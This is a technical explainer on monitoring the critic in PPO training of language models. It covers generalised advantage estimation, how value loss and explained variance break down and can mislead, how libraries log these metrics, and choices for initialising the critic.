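# Monitoring the Critic in PPO Training of Language Models: Value Loss and Explained Variance

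## What the critic does in PPO for language models

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm used late in a language model's training to make high-reward responses more likely. It trains two networks together, the policy and the critic. The policy is the language model itself. The critic, which many papers call the value model, predicts how much reward is still to come for a partly written response. PPO compares the actual outcome with that prediction and uses the difference to determine which tokens the policy should produce more or less often.

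The critic's purpose is to make the policy's updates less noisy, and users never see its output. Under one common setting, a very inaccurate critic does little worse than waste samples, but under another it can push the policy in the wrong direction. The difference depends mostly on a single parameter, lambda.

### One round of training

In each round, the policy first writes responses to a batch of prompts, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training library, uses 32 prompts per round and 16 responses per prompt, for a rollout batch of 512 responses.

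Each response then needs a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model. Developers usually build one by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number at the last token, and training it on pairs of responses to give the higher number to the one people preferred (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*). In training on verifiable rewards, an ordinary program computes the score, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running unit tests on code.

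Whether the reward comes from a reward model or a checker changes what the critic has to learn. A reward model's score is a real number on an arbitrary scale, and the policy can drift into text that the reward model overrates. Zheng and colleagues saw rewards climb in plain PPO runs while human and GPT-4 judges found the responses no better. A checker typically returns 0 or 1, so the value of a half-written response is the probability that the policy will finish it correctly. The scale can still vary with configuration. NVIDIA's reference settings map 0 and 1 to −1 and 1, so a prediction of 0 means even odds, leaving aside a deduction for overlong responses.

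RLHF penalizes the policy for drifting from the model it started as. A frozen copy of that model, the reference model, computes probabilities for the tokens the policy wrote, and the training code subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The penalty preserves some variety in the policy's output and keeps it close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. PPO applies the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that many reasoning set-ups with verifiable rewards have switched the penalty off, and NVIDIA's maths configuration sets its weight to zero.

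Next the critic makes one prediction for each token position. It is usually a language model of the same size as the policy, with a small extra layer that outputs one number. From the rewards and the predictions the code computes an advantage Aₜ for every token t, an estimate of how much better things went than the critic expected. The policy update then maximises, averaged over tokens,

min( ρₜAₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

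Here ρₜ is the probability that the updated policy gives to token t, divided by the probability that the policy gave it when it wrote the response, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. A positive advantage pushes ρₜ up and a negative one pushes it down. Once ρₜ rises above 1 + ε in the first case, or falls below 1 − ε in the second, that token's gradient is zero. Lambert says that one to four gradient steps per batch is common. With only one step, ρₜ is still 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping has no effect.

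A separate update moves the critic's predictions towards the returns computed from the batch. NVIDIA's library updates the critic before the policy, while Zheng and colleagues list the policy update first. The order doesn't affect the current batch's advantages, because the code computes them before either update, using the critic's predictions on the newly generated responses.

### Return, true value and the critic's loss

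Reinforcement learning has a standard vocabulary for this, and it fits text rather neatly. The state sₜ is the prompt plus all tokens before position t. The action is the next token, and the next state is the old one with that token appended. The return from token t is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the response:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) shrinks later rewards. Almost all language-model work sets it to 1, because the score applies to the whole response and there is no good reason to give early tokens less credit. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the remaining rewards, including any remaining KL penalties.

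The critic tries to predict the true value of a state, which is the average return the current policy would get if it continued from that prefix many times. Each policy update changes the true values, so the critic's target moves. Individual returns also vary around the true value. If the policy finishes a certain prefix correctly seven times in ten, the true value under a 0/1 checker is 0.7, but every observed return is 0 or 1. A perfect critic would predict 0.7 and still have an average squared error of 0.21 on that prefix. This minimum error affects both value loss and explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's fit.

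The critic's loss is the mean of (V(sₜ) − target)² over the response tokens, where V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction. NVIDIA and Lambert multiply this by one half. The simplest target is the observed return, but most implementations use a blend of observed rewards and the critic's own predictions, which they get from the advantage calculation.

### Generalised advantage estimation

The building block is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

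δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

with V set to zero after the last token. For a token in the middle of a response that earns no reward of its own, this is simply how far the critic's prediction moved when the policy added the token. With a perfect critic and γ = 1 it would equal the true advantage, the gap between the expected return after this particular token and the average over all tokens that the policy might have chosen.

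No critic is perfect, so there is a choice to make. One can trust the critic and use δₜ alone, which has little noise but inherits every mistake in V(sₜ₊₁). Or one can wait for the end and use Gₜ − V(sₜ), which rests on a real outcome but carries all the luck of the tokens that came afterwards. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two with a parameter λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

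The code computes the advantages backwards from the last token, using Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁. The critic's target is the advantage plus the old prediction, Aₜ + V(sₜ). A common default for λ is 0.95.

Suppose a checker marks a four-token response correct, so the reward is 1 at the last token and 0 before it. There is no KL penalty, γ = 1, and the critic's predictions before the four tokens are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8.

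| Token | Prediction | TD error | Advantage, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Target, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4425 | 0.9425 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3605 | 0.9605 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

With λ = 1, working backward from the last token, the advantages are 0.2 for token 4, 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for token 3, −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 for token 2, and 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 for token 1. With λ = 0.95, the sum carried back shrinks by 5% at each step, so token 3 gets 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.59 and token 2 gets −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.3605.

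Every advantage in the λ = 1 column equals 1 minus the prediction. This holds in general. When one adds up the TD errors from token t onwards, each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the reward and −V(sₜ) survive. So with γ = λ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, Aₜ = R − V(sₜ). Token 2 shows what this means in practice: the critic's prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after it, yet the token gets a positive advantage because the answer turned out right. With λ = 0 it would get −0.2. (A KL penalty only changes R into the return from that token. If each of the four tokens cost 0.01, the first token's return would be 0.96 and the last one's 0.99.)

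The choice between λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 matters little for a four-token response but a great deal for a long one. The final reward enters the first token's advantage with weight λ raised to the number of tokens that follow. In a 100-token response with λ = 0.95, that weight is 0.95^99, or about 0.006. The critic's own predictions at later tokens therefore make up more than 99% of the outcome estimate used for the first token.

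The runs in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) use two remedies for this problem. Decoupled GAE trains the critic on real returns by setting λ = 1 for its targets, and uses a separate λ for the policy's advantages. Length-adaptive GAE sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(αH) for a response of H tokens. For long responses, this keeps the first token's weight on the real return near e^(−1/α) regardless of length, which is about 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5.

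### Why the baseline drops out, and when it does not

At λ = 1, the critic only supplies a baseline, which is a number subtracted from the return. Subtracting it doesn't change the expected policy gradient as long as the baseline depends on the state and not on the token sampled there.

In a toy case, the policy chooses one token, A or B, with equal probability. A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. A single parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the choice. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 when the policy samples A and −0.5 when it samples B, and each sample contributes that gradient times (reward − baseline). With no baseline, the two contributions are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, both are 0.25, so the average is unchanged and the variance is zero. With a baseline of 10, far above either reward, they are −4.5 and 5. The average is still 0.25,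 but a small batch could easily give a gradient estimate with the wrong sign.

The general proof is one line. For a baseline b(s), the extra term in the expected gradient is

Σₐ π(a|s) · b(s) · ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities π(a|s) of all possible next tokens a sum to 1 however the parameters change. A critic at λ = 1 can therefore be wrong everywhere without biasing the gradient. It costs variance, which larger batches can buy back. The same argument permits a critic that sees more than the policy does: Wei and colleagues gave the critic in their maths runs the reference answer and a worked solution, neither of which depends on the token that the policy is about to sample.

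The proof covers the plain policy gradient, and PPO differs from it slightly. The clip depends on the sign of the advantage, so after the first gradient step on a batch, a bad baseline can also change which tokens the clip removes from the gradient. Rescaling the advantages across the batch, as NVIDIA's settings do by default, is another difference.

Below λ = 1 the argument itself fails. Write e(s) for the critic's error, its prediction minus the true value. With γ = 1, that error changes the advantage of token t by

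−e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) · [ e(sₜ₊₁) + λe(sₜ₊₂) + λ²e(sₜ₊₃) + … ]

The first term is a baseline and drops out. The states in the bracket all contain token t, so the critic's errors on them can depend on which token was chosen, and averaging over more samples need not cancel them. For example, if the critic overrates any response that contains the phrase "let me double-check", the tokens of that phrase get positive advantage whether or not checking helps. Low λ is still a reasonable choice when the critic is good, because the bracket shrinks with the critic's errors and low λ also reduces the noise from later tokens. How good the critic has to be is an empirical question, and people have disagreed about it for most of the method's short history.

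### Critics in RLHF, their decline and their return

At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train language models against reward models they had fitted to human comparisons. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) applied the same method to general instruction-following. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to InstructGPT. In the set-up of Zheng and colleagues (2023), for example, the policy, critic, reward model and reference model were all loaded during training, and the critic started from the reward model's weights.

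DeepSeek's 2024 paper DeepSeekMath introduced the main alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipped objective but discards the critic. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct, the mean is 0.25, the sample standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are 1.5 for the correct response and −0.5 for each of the others. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If all the responses in a group succeed or all fail, their advantages are zero and the group adds nothing to the reward signal.

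GRPO spread quickly after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1 in 2025. Yang and colleagues give two reasons for this shift away from critics. First, training can restart from any prompt and sample as many responses as needed, so repeated sampling can replace a learned baseline. Second, a critic as large as the policy roughly doubles the memory that training needs. They report that ReMax, an early critic-free method, halved memory use and doubled throughput compared with PPO at equal task performance. Lambert adds that there was no settled good practice for training a value function from a language model.

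Long tasks weaken the case for averaging over many sampled attempts. In the terminal-agent runs of Wei and colleagues, where a checker scores work on a command line, one attempt can take 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, so sampling a whole group takes a lot of compute. A group average also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an attempt. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained a critic for agents that search and call tools, with one reward at the very end. In 2,048 attempts from one search-agent run, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within an attempt. The predictions therefore do change when the agent receives a response from its environment, as one would want, but the figure doesn't show whether they change by the right amount.

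Researchers who have returned to using critics disagree about what went wrong earlier. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes the problem to the usual critic design, which outputs a single number per token, and replaces it with a generative critic. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) points to the training objective: in PPO runs on maths problems, the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat within a response even where the true value changed sharply. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which also uses maths problems with a checker, mainly faults the update recipe rather than the value network, reporting that the instability recedes once each policy update is small and low in variance. These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different fixes, so it matters whether researchers can distinguish them using the metrics logged during training.

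## How to compute and read value loss and explained variance

Value loss and explained variance (EV) both compare the critic's predictions with observed returns, which include randomness that no critic can predict. The amount of randomness changes as the policy improves, so either metric can get worse even while the critic gets better.

### What value loss is made of

Let V*(s) be the true value of state s. An observed return is G = V*(s) + ε, where the noise ε averages zero over many continuations from s. The critic's prediction is V(s) = V*(s) + e(s), with e(s) its error. The expected value loss, measured against actual returns, is then

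E[(V(s) − G)²] = E[(e(s) − ε)²] = b² + P_A + R

Here b, the critic offset, is the average of e(s) over all states, and P_A is the variance of e(s) across states. R, the return noise, is the variance of returns from the same state, averaged over states. The cross term −2E[e(s)ε] is zero because ε averages to zero at every state, whatever the critic's error is there.

Only b² and P_A depend on the critic, and with a 0/1 checker they are often the smaller part of the loss. If a prefix has a true value of 0.7, a perfect critic has an expected loss of 0.21, and a critic that predicts 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.22. An error of ten percentage points therefore raises the loss by less than 5%.

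The noise also changes as the policy changes. For a prompt with success rate p, the noise is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. If training raises a prompt's success rate from 10% to 50% and then to 95%, a perfect critic's loss on that prompt rises and then falls solely because the policy changed.

### Explained variance and what its values mean

Explained variance compares the spread of the residuals with the spread of the returns:

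EV = 1 − Var(G − V(s)) / Var(G)

The residual G − V(s) equals ε − e(s), so its variance is P_A + R. The offset has dropped out, because adding a constant doesn't change a variance. The variance of the returns is P_B + R, where P_B is the variance of the true value across states. Substituting both gives

EV = 1 − (P_A + R) / (P_B + R) = (P_B − P_A) / (P_B + R)

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, derive this formula for training on verifiable rewards and use the sign of EV to decide when not to use the critic. They point out that R appears only in the denominator. More noise therefore shrinks EV towards zero but can't change its sign.

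An EV of 1 requires noiseless returns and a critic whose error is the same in every state. An EV of 0 means the critic's error varies as much as the returns do, as happens when the critic predicts the same number everywhere. An EV below 0 means that subtracting the critic's predictions from the returns leaves more variance than subtracting a constant would.

With λ = 1 and a single final reward, the raw advantage is G − V(s), so 1 − EV is the share of the return variance that remains in the advantages. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) interprets EV this way in experiments on reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards. An EV of 0.64 means the advantages have 36% of the variance of the returns.

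Pan and colleagues describe P_A as the critic's estimation noise, but it also includes systematic errors. If a critic ranks every state correctly but its predictions deviate from their mean k times as far as the true values do, then P_A = (1 − k)²P_B, and EV is 2k − k² times its maximum possible value. With k = 0.5, EV is 75% of that maximum. With k = 2, EV is zero even though rescaling the predictions would make them perfect, so an EV of zero doesn't prove that the critic has learned nothing.

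EV has no lower bound because P_A has no upper bound. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent on command-line tasks, with a program checking the results. In an early run with a 0/1 reward and an untrained critic, EV started at −33.6, so the residuals had 34.6 times the variance of the returns. EV was negative at 30 of the 58 logged steps.

A small denominator can also produce very negative values. If nearly all the responses in a batch succeed, Var(G) is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies modest critic errors. If they all succeed and there is no KL penalty, the formula divides by zero.

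### Why a perfect critic can score zero

Setting P_A to zero gives the highest EV that any critic can reach:

maximum EV = P_B / (P_B + R)

This ceiling depends on the policy and the prompts. For example, a 0/1 checker might score two batches, with values taken right after the prompt, before the policy has written anything. In the first batch, the policy succeeds 90% of the time on half the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. The true values are 0.9 and 0.1, so P_B = 0.4² = 0.16 and R = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the second batch, the policy succeeds 95% of the time on every prompt. The true value is always 0.95, so P_B = 0 and R = 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

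| Critic | Loss, 90%/10% prompts | EV, 90%/10% prompts | Loss, all prompts at 95% | EV, all prompts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, no offset | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.0575 | −0.21 |
| Perfect except 0.5 too low everywhere | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.2975 | 0 |

If training takes the policy from the first batch to the second, a perfect critic's EV falls from 0.64 to 0 while its loss nearly halves. The EV of a critic with constant accuracy, in the second row, falls from 0.60 to −0.21. Both drops occur because the prompts no longer differ in expected return, but someone who looked only at EV would conclude that the critic had broken down.

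Developers who sample several responses per prompt can estimate this ceiling from data they already have. The variance of returns within each prompt's group, averaged over prompts, estimates R at the prompt state. Subtracting it from the total variance gives P_B. The within-group variances need the usual n − 1 correction, or R is underestimated. Making the same estimate at later positions requires sampling extra continuations from the prefix.

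The ceiling on EV usually rises along a response. Just before the last token, the outcome is practically settled, so even for the 95% prompts the true values are close to 1 or 0, almost no noise remains, and a perfect critic's EV is near 1. When a library pools all token positions into a single EV, the ceiling lies between its values at the start and end of the response.

The critic's inputs also affect EV. Venkatraman and colleagues gave some of their critics a reference answer or the other responses to the same prompt. Extra information like this can only lower the smallest achievable squared error, because some of what looked like noise becomes predictable. A critic that sees the answer can therefore reach a higher EV than one that doesn't, so a gap in EV between them needn't mean that one has trained better.

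### Offsets

The bottom row of the table shows that a constant error does not affect EV. A critic whose predictions are all 0.5 too low has the same EV as a perfect critic, but its loss is higher by 0.5² = 0.25.

An offset doesn't bias the policy gradient at λ = 1, but it does make it noisier. For the 90%/10% prompts, the mean squared advantage with this critic is 0.34. Using the average return of 0.5 as the baseline for every response would give 0.25. So despite its EV of 0.64, the critic is a worse baseline than a constant, unless whitening removes the offset by subtracting the batch mean from the advantages.

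Comparing the mean prediction with the mean actual return shows whether the critic's predictions have a constant offset. The logged "return" also works well for this check at λ = 1, but at lower λ it is the GAE target, which contains the critic's own predictions and inherits most of their offset. With γ = 1, if every prediction is off by b, the target at a token followed by n others is off by b(1 − λⁿ), so the prediction and target differ by only bλⁿ because of the offset. For λ = 0.95, the difference between the two means shows about 20% of the true offset when averaged over a 100-token response, and about 2% over a 1,000-token response.

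### Differences between prompts and within a response

Much of a critic's EV can come from predicting how hard each prompt is. In the 90%/10% example, the outcome is settled by the state just before the final token, so a perfect critic has an EV of 1 there. A critic that ignores the response and outputs only the prompt's average success rate, 0.9 or 0.1, still has an EV of 0.64.

Computing EV separately among the responses to each prompt distinguishes the two critics. The perfect critic still scores 1, but the second scores exactly 0, because subtracting the same number from every return in a group leaves their variance unchanged. At the prompt state, within-prompt EV is 0 for every critic, since all responses to a prompt share that state.

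The distinction matters because GRPO's group mean already estimates prompt difficulty without a second network, so a critic adds something only if it distinguishes good partial responses from bad ones. Pooled EV could be high even for the comparatively flat predictions that *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* reported.

Pan and colleagues use both versions. Their formula for batch EV takes a set of responses to one prompt, which suits the comparison with a group mean. For a run on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, however, they describe computing it over all 128 attempts in the update batch (16 × 8, presumably 16 puzzles with eight attempts each). Only the second version includes differences in difficulty between puzzles, so the two values can differ even in sign.

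Pooled EV is hard to interpret in the main training run of *T1*, where the reward was the number of tests passed divided by 20 and EV settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The median task has four tests and the largest has about 35. Solving a four-test task completely earns 0.2, while solving a 30-test task earns 1.5, so a critic could get a fairly high EV by recognising from the instructions which tasks have many tests. That would be useful to Yang and colleagues, who sampled one response per task and so had no group mean to use instead. But the pooled EV doesn't show how well the critic judged progress within a task, and nobody can compute the within-prompt EV from a single response per task.

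At a within-prompt EV of 0, the critic breaks even with a baseline equal to the exact mean return, but a real group only estimates that mean. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate the error of this estimate for a 0/1 reward. If the baseline for one response is the average reward of the other K − 1, its variance is p(1 − p)/(K − 1), where p is the probability of a reward of 1. At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.19 for groups of eight and 0.13 for groups of 16. Including this error moves the break-even point for a critic without an offset to −1/(K − 1), or about −0.14 for groups of eight. A slightly negative EV is therefore no reason to prefer a small group's mean to the critic. An EV computed from eight responses is also very uncertain, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they give no bounds on that uncertainty.

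### Reward scale, normalisation and the KL coefficient

Value loss has units of reward squared, so it can only be interpreted relative to the reward scale. If a checker gives rewards of 0 or 1, always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, and a loss of 0.5 would be very poor. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the PPO documentation for its TRL library, includes an RLHF example with two responses whose reward-model scores are about 3.9 and 6.8. On that scale, a loss of 0.5 might be excellent.

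Constants in the code also change the value loss, even when the critic is equally good. A perfect critic on the 90%/10% prompts has a loss of 0.09 with rewards of 0 and 1. NVIDIA's mapping of the rewards to −1 and 1 doubles every deviation, which raises the loss to 0.36. The factor of one half reduces it to 0.18, and a further scaling factor of 0.4 in the same settings reduces it to 0.072. EV stays the same throughout, provided the critic's predictions are rescaled along with the rewards.

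A scale that changes during training is worse, since it moves the critic's target. Yang and colleagues chose a fixed divisor of 20 for this reason and rejected dividing by the largest test count in each batch. If that largest count were 20 in one batch and 35 in the next, passing ten tests would earn 0.5 in the first and 0.29 in the second. A critic that had fitted the first scale perfectly would then predict 1.75 times the true value in every state, and its EV would fall to 44% of the ceiling (2k − k² with k = 1.75) without any change in the policy. Normalising rewards by a running standard deviation has the same effect whenever that deviation changes.

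In RLHF the target also depends on β, the coefficient that multiplies the KL penalties in the return. With TRL's default β of 0.05, a response that accumulates a total KL of 10, spread evenly over its tokens, has a remaining penalty of 0.5 at the start. Doubling β raises that penalty to 1.0. Until the critic adapts, its predictions are 0.5 too high at the start of the response, 0.25 too high in the middle and about right at the end, which adds an offset of 0.25 and an error variance of about 0.02. Developers can change β by hand, and verl, a widely used open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, also has an adaptive controller that changes it during training.

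The KL penalty can also inflate EV. Returns rise towards the end of a response because fewer penalties remain, and this predictable rise counts towards P_B. A critic that had learned only how far along the response each token is could therefore have a positive EV in an RLHF run.

### Measurement choices that change EV

The choice of target can distort EV the most. Suppose every prompt succeeds half the time and every response has 100 tokens. Half the prompts are geometry problems and half are algebra problems, and the subject doesn't affect success. The critic nevertheless predicts 0.8 at every token for geometry and 0.2 for algebra. With actual returns as the target, the residual variance is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 and EV is −0.36, as it should be for a misleading critic.

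If the same critic is measured against GAE targets with λ = 0.95, the target at a token followed by n others is the critic's prediction plus 0.95ⁿ(G − V). The target therefore almost equals the prediction except near the end of the response. Over all 100 tokens, the residual variance is about 0.035 and the target variance is about 0.089, which gives an EV of 0.61. With 1,000-token responses, the EV would be 0.96, even though the critic is no better.

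NVIDIA defines its logged EV in terms of GAE returns. Its reference configuration uses λ = 0.95, with no separate λ for the critic's targets, and allows responses of up to 14,336 tokens, so a high EV there is weak evidence of a good critic. Setting `gae_lambda_value` to 1.0 makes the critic's targets the actual returns. The *T1* and *LE CRITIQUE* runs used λ = 1 throughout, so this problem doesn't affect their EV figures.

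The loss and EV also depend on whether the predictions were made before or after an update. Once the critic has trained on a batch, its errors correlate with the noise in that batch, and the cross term in the loss no longer vanishes. The loss can then fall below R, and EV can exceed its ceiling. A critic that memorised every return would reach a loss of 0 and an EV of 1 on that batch but might predict the next one badly. The predictions used for the advantages are made before the update, so they are the right ones for EV. A loss averaged over the whole update is harder to interpret because after the first pass the critic has already trained on the batch's returns. NVIDIA's configuration, for example, makes four passes over each batch.

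Weighting affects explained variance (EV) when response length correlates with difficulty. Suppose the 90% prompts get responses of 100 tokens and the 10% prompts get responses of 1,000, and for simplicity that the true value stays at its starting level throughout. Counting each response once gives an EV ceiling of 0.64. If each token is counted once instead, ten elevenths of the data come from hard prompts, which reduces P_B to about 0.053 and the ceiling to 0.37. A change in response lengths during training can therefore change token-level EV by itself.

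Including padding in the EV calculation can make a useless critic look useful. Padding consists of dummy tokens added to shorter responses so that the code can process responses of different lengths together. Suppose half of all positions are padding, with a return and a prediction of 0, and on the real tokens the critic always predicts 0.5 for returns that are 0 or 1 equally often. The correct EV is 0, because the residual variance and the return variance are both 0.25. Including the padding reduces the residual variance to 0.125 but the return variance only to 0.1875, which raises EV to 0.33.

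Agents that use tools raise a related problem, because their transcripts contain text the policy didn't write. verl's GAE code skips those tokens by carrying the next policy token's advantage back across them. It then adds the critic's prediction at every position to get the returns, so tool-output tokens also get a meaningless "return" that the metric code has to leave out. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.trainer.verl.utils*, part of a library built on verl, selects returns for its statistics with the attention mask, which marks all text that isn't padding. In runs with tool output, its mean return would include these positions.

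Large runs spread a batch over many devices, and averaging the EVs from each device gives the wrong result. If all the 90% prompts are on one device and all the 10% prompts are on another, a perfect critic has an EV of 0 on each device but 0.64 on the pooled data. A single device with almost uniform returns can also dominate the average. For example, seven devices at 0.6 and one at −5 average −0.1. Yang and colleagues pool the variances across devices for this reason. Each device only has to report its number of tokens, and the sum and sum of squares of both its returns and its residuals. verl's general `reduce_metrics` function combines lists of logged values by mean, maximum or minimum. It can average losses from equal-sized shards, but it can't recover a pooled EV from per-device EVs.

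### What training libraries log

Metric names differ between libraries, and the same name can refer to different quantities. In NeMo RL and verl logs, "returns" are the critic's targets, which equal the actual returns only when the λ used to compute them is 1.

| Quantity | Name in the logs |
|---|---|
| Value loss | `critic/loss` (NeMo RL), `loss/value_avg` (TRL), `train/critic/value_loss` (RLinf) |
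| Explained variance | `critic/explained_var` (NeMo RL), `critic/vf_explained_var` (verl) |
| Mean prediction | `critic/values_mean` (NeMo RL), `critic/values/mean` (verl) |
| Mean target | `critic/returns_mean` (NeMo RL), `critic/returns/mean` (verl) |

TRL's list of metrics doesn't include explained variance, the mean prediction or the mean return. TRL users who want explained variance have to add a few lines of code to keep the per-token predictions and the actual returns. With TRL's default λ of 0.95 and the usual GAE targets, `loss/value_avg` would compare predicted values with a blend of rewards and predictions, although Hugging Face describes it as the difference between the predicted value and the actual reward. The *Training Metrics* reference page for RLinf, another library, lists the value loss among the statistics that RLinf logs at every actor update.

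A documented metric may not actually be computed. ModelScope's metric function is a modified copy of verl's, and its description still lists `critic/vf_explained_var` and the statistics on predicted values, but the code computes neither.

Some libraries also clip explained variance at a lower bound. The `explained_variance` function in RLlib, Ray's general reinforcement learning library, returns −1 whenever the true value is below −1. It would return −1 for the *T1* critic's −33.6, and the curve would stay flat while the critic improved from −33.6 to −1.

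## Choosing the critic's starting weights and training it before the policy

The critic whose explained variance started at −33.6 had received no training before the policy's first update. Developers can avoid such a start by choosing better initial weights or by critic warmup, training the critic for a while before the policy changes. Warmup has become common. Developers agree less about the initial weights, and the experiments with conflicting results also differ in reward type, response length and λ.

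### Three starting points

In RLHF, the critic traditionally starts from the reward model's weights. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a critic with 6 billion parameters that started from a reward model of the same size, even when the policy had 175 billion. A reward model already outputs a single number on the right scale, and it has learned which kinds of response score well. *Tulu 3* (2024) also started the critic from a general reward model, but used it with verifiable rewards, which come from a checker that tests whether a response is correct. The reward model's output is no longer on the right scale in that setting, because preference scores and the checker's rewards have different units.

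A second option is to start the critic from the same supervised model as the policy. Developers replace the model's output layer with a value head, a new layer that produces one number. This critic can process text as well as the policy can, but it has not been trained on the reward.

The third option is to start from a critic trained in an earlier run or a separate warmup. This critic has already learned to score unfinished responses, but from a different policy's outputs and perhaps on different tasks or with a different reward.

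### Why a reward model is not yet a critic

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarisation, shows a reward model's output at every token of one summary. The output is −4.87 after the first token and stays between about −4.5 and −7 for the next five. It is still −3.93 three tokens before the end marker, then rises to −1.83, 0.24 and, at the marker, 0.65. Outputs before the end were almost always negative with every policy and reward model the paper examined.

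This happens because the reward model's loss applies only to the score at the end marker, so its earlier outputs aren't trained to be meaningful. But a critic should predict the average final score from the first token onwards. If 0.65 is a typical score for this prompt, the first prediction is about 5.5 too low, for a squared error of about 30. Scores from this size of reward model had a variance of only 2.7 on validation summaries. Much of the error is an offset shared by nearly all positions, so explained variance would understate it.

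The reward model's training covered only its output at the end marker, and PPO doesn't use the critic's output there. The critic's prediction for a token comes from the text before that token, and the code sets the value after the last token to zero. The score at the end marker therefore enters the calculation only as the reward.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a reward model for RLHF that scores prefixes sensibly, using a method called temporally coherent reward modelling. In its experiments, a critic started from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, while the coherent model could serve as a critic from the start. Using one frozen copy as both reward model and critic cut peak memory by 27% and step time by 19%, with comparable reward scores on validation prompts. But a frozen critic can't adapt as the policy changes, so this saving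 depends on the policy staying fairly close to where it began.

### How low early scores shorten responses

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a checker, using the usual RLHF settings, with a critic started from a reward model and λ = 0.95. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and responses became much shorter. The checker scored only the final answer and did not reward short responses, so Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by token position. The earlier a token came, the more its advantage was biased upwards. They attribute this to the reward model's low scores for incomplete text, which make the critic's prediction rise as the response nears completion. Each rise counts as a positive TD error.

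High advantages on early tokens aren't enough to shorten responses, since an error that depends only on the state drops out of the expected gradient. But an error of this kind also affects the choice between stopping and continuing. Suppose the true value is 0.5 everywhere and the critic predicts −4 for every unfinished response. A token that ends the response gets an average advantage of 0.5 − (−4) = 4.5. If the policy instead picks a token that 100 more tokens will follow, the TD errors are zero until the last one, and the advantage is 0.95^100 × 4.5, or about 0.03. Both choices earn the same reward on average, yet the update favours stopping. At λ = 1 both get 4.5 and the preference disappears. (A critic that predicted 5 everywhere would favour continuing.)

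Tokens that only make a response look nearly finished benefit in the same way, because the critic's prediction jumps when they appear. After Yuan and colleagues trained the critic on the initial policy's own responses, response length no longer collapsed.

### Three experiments that disagree

In RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter policy, Zheng and colleagues compared three critics: one started from the reward model, one started from the supervised model with a random value head, and one trained before the policy. All three led to similar results, with differences only early in training. They still recommended training the critic first, in place of learning-rate warmup, because it made the start more stable. Their runs also normalised and clipped the rewards and applied a KL penalty, which may have limited the damage a bad critic could do. They stopped many of their exploratory runs once they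 had seen enough to compare methods, so they could have missed a slow divergence.

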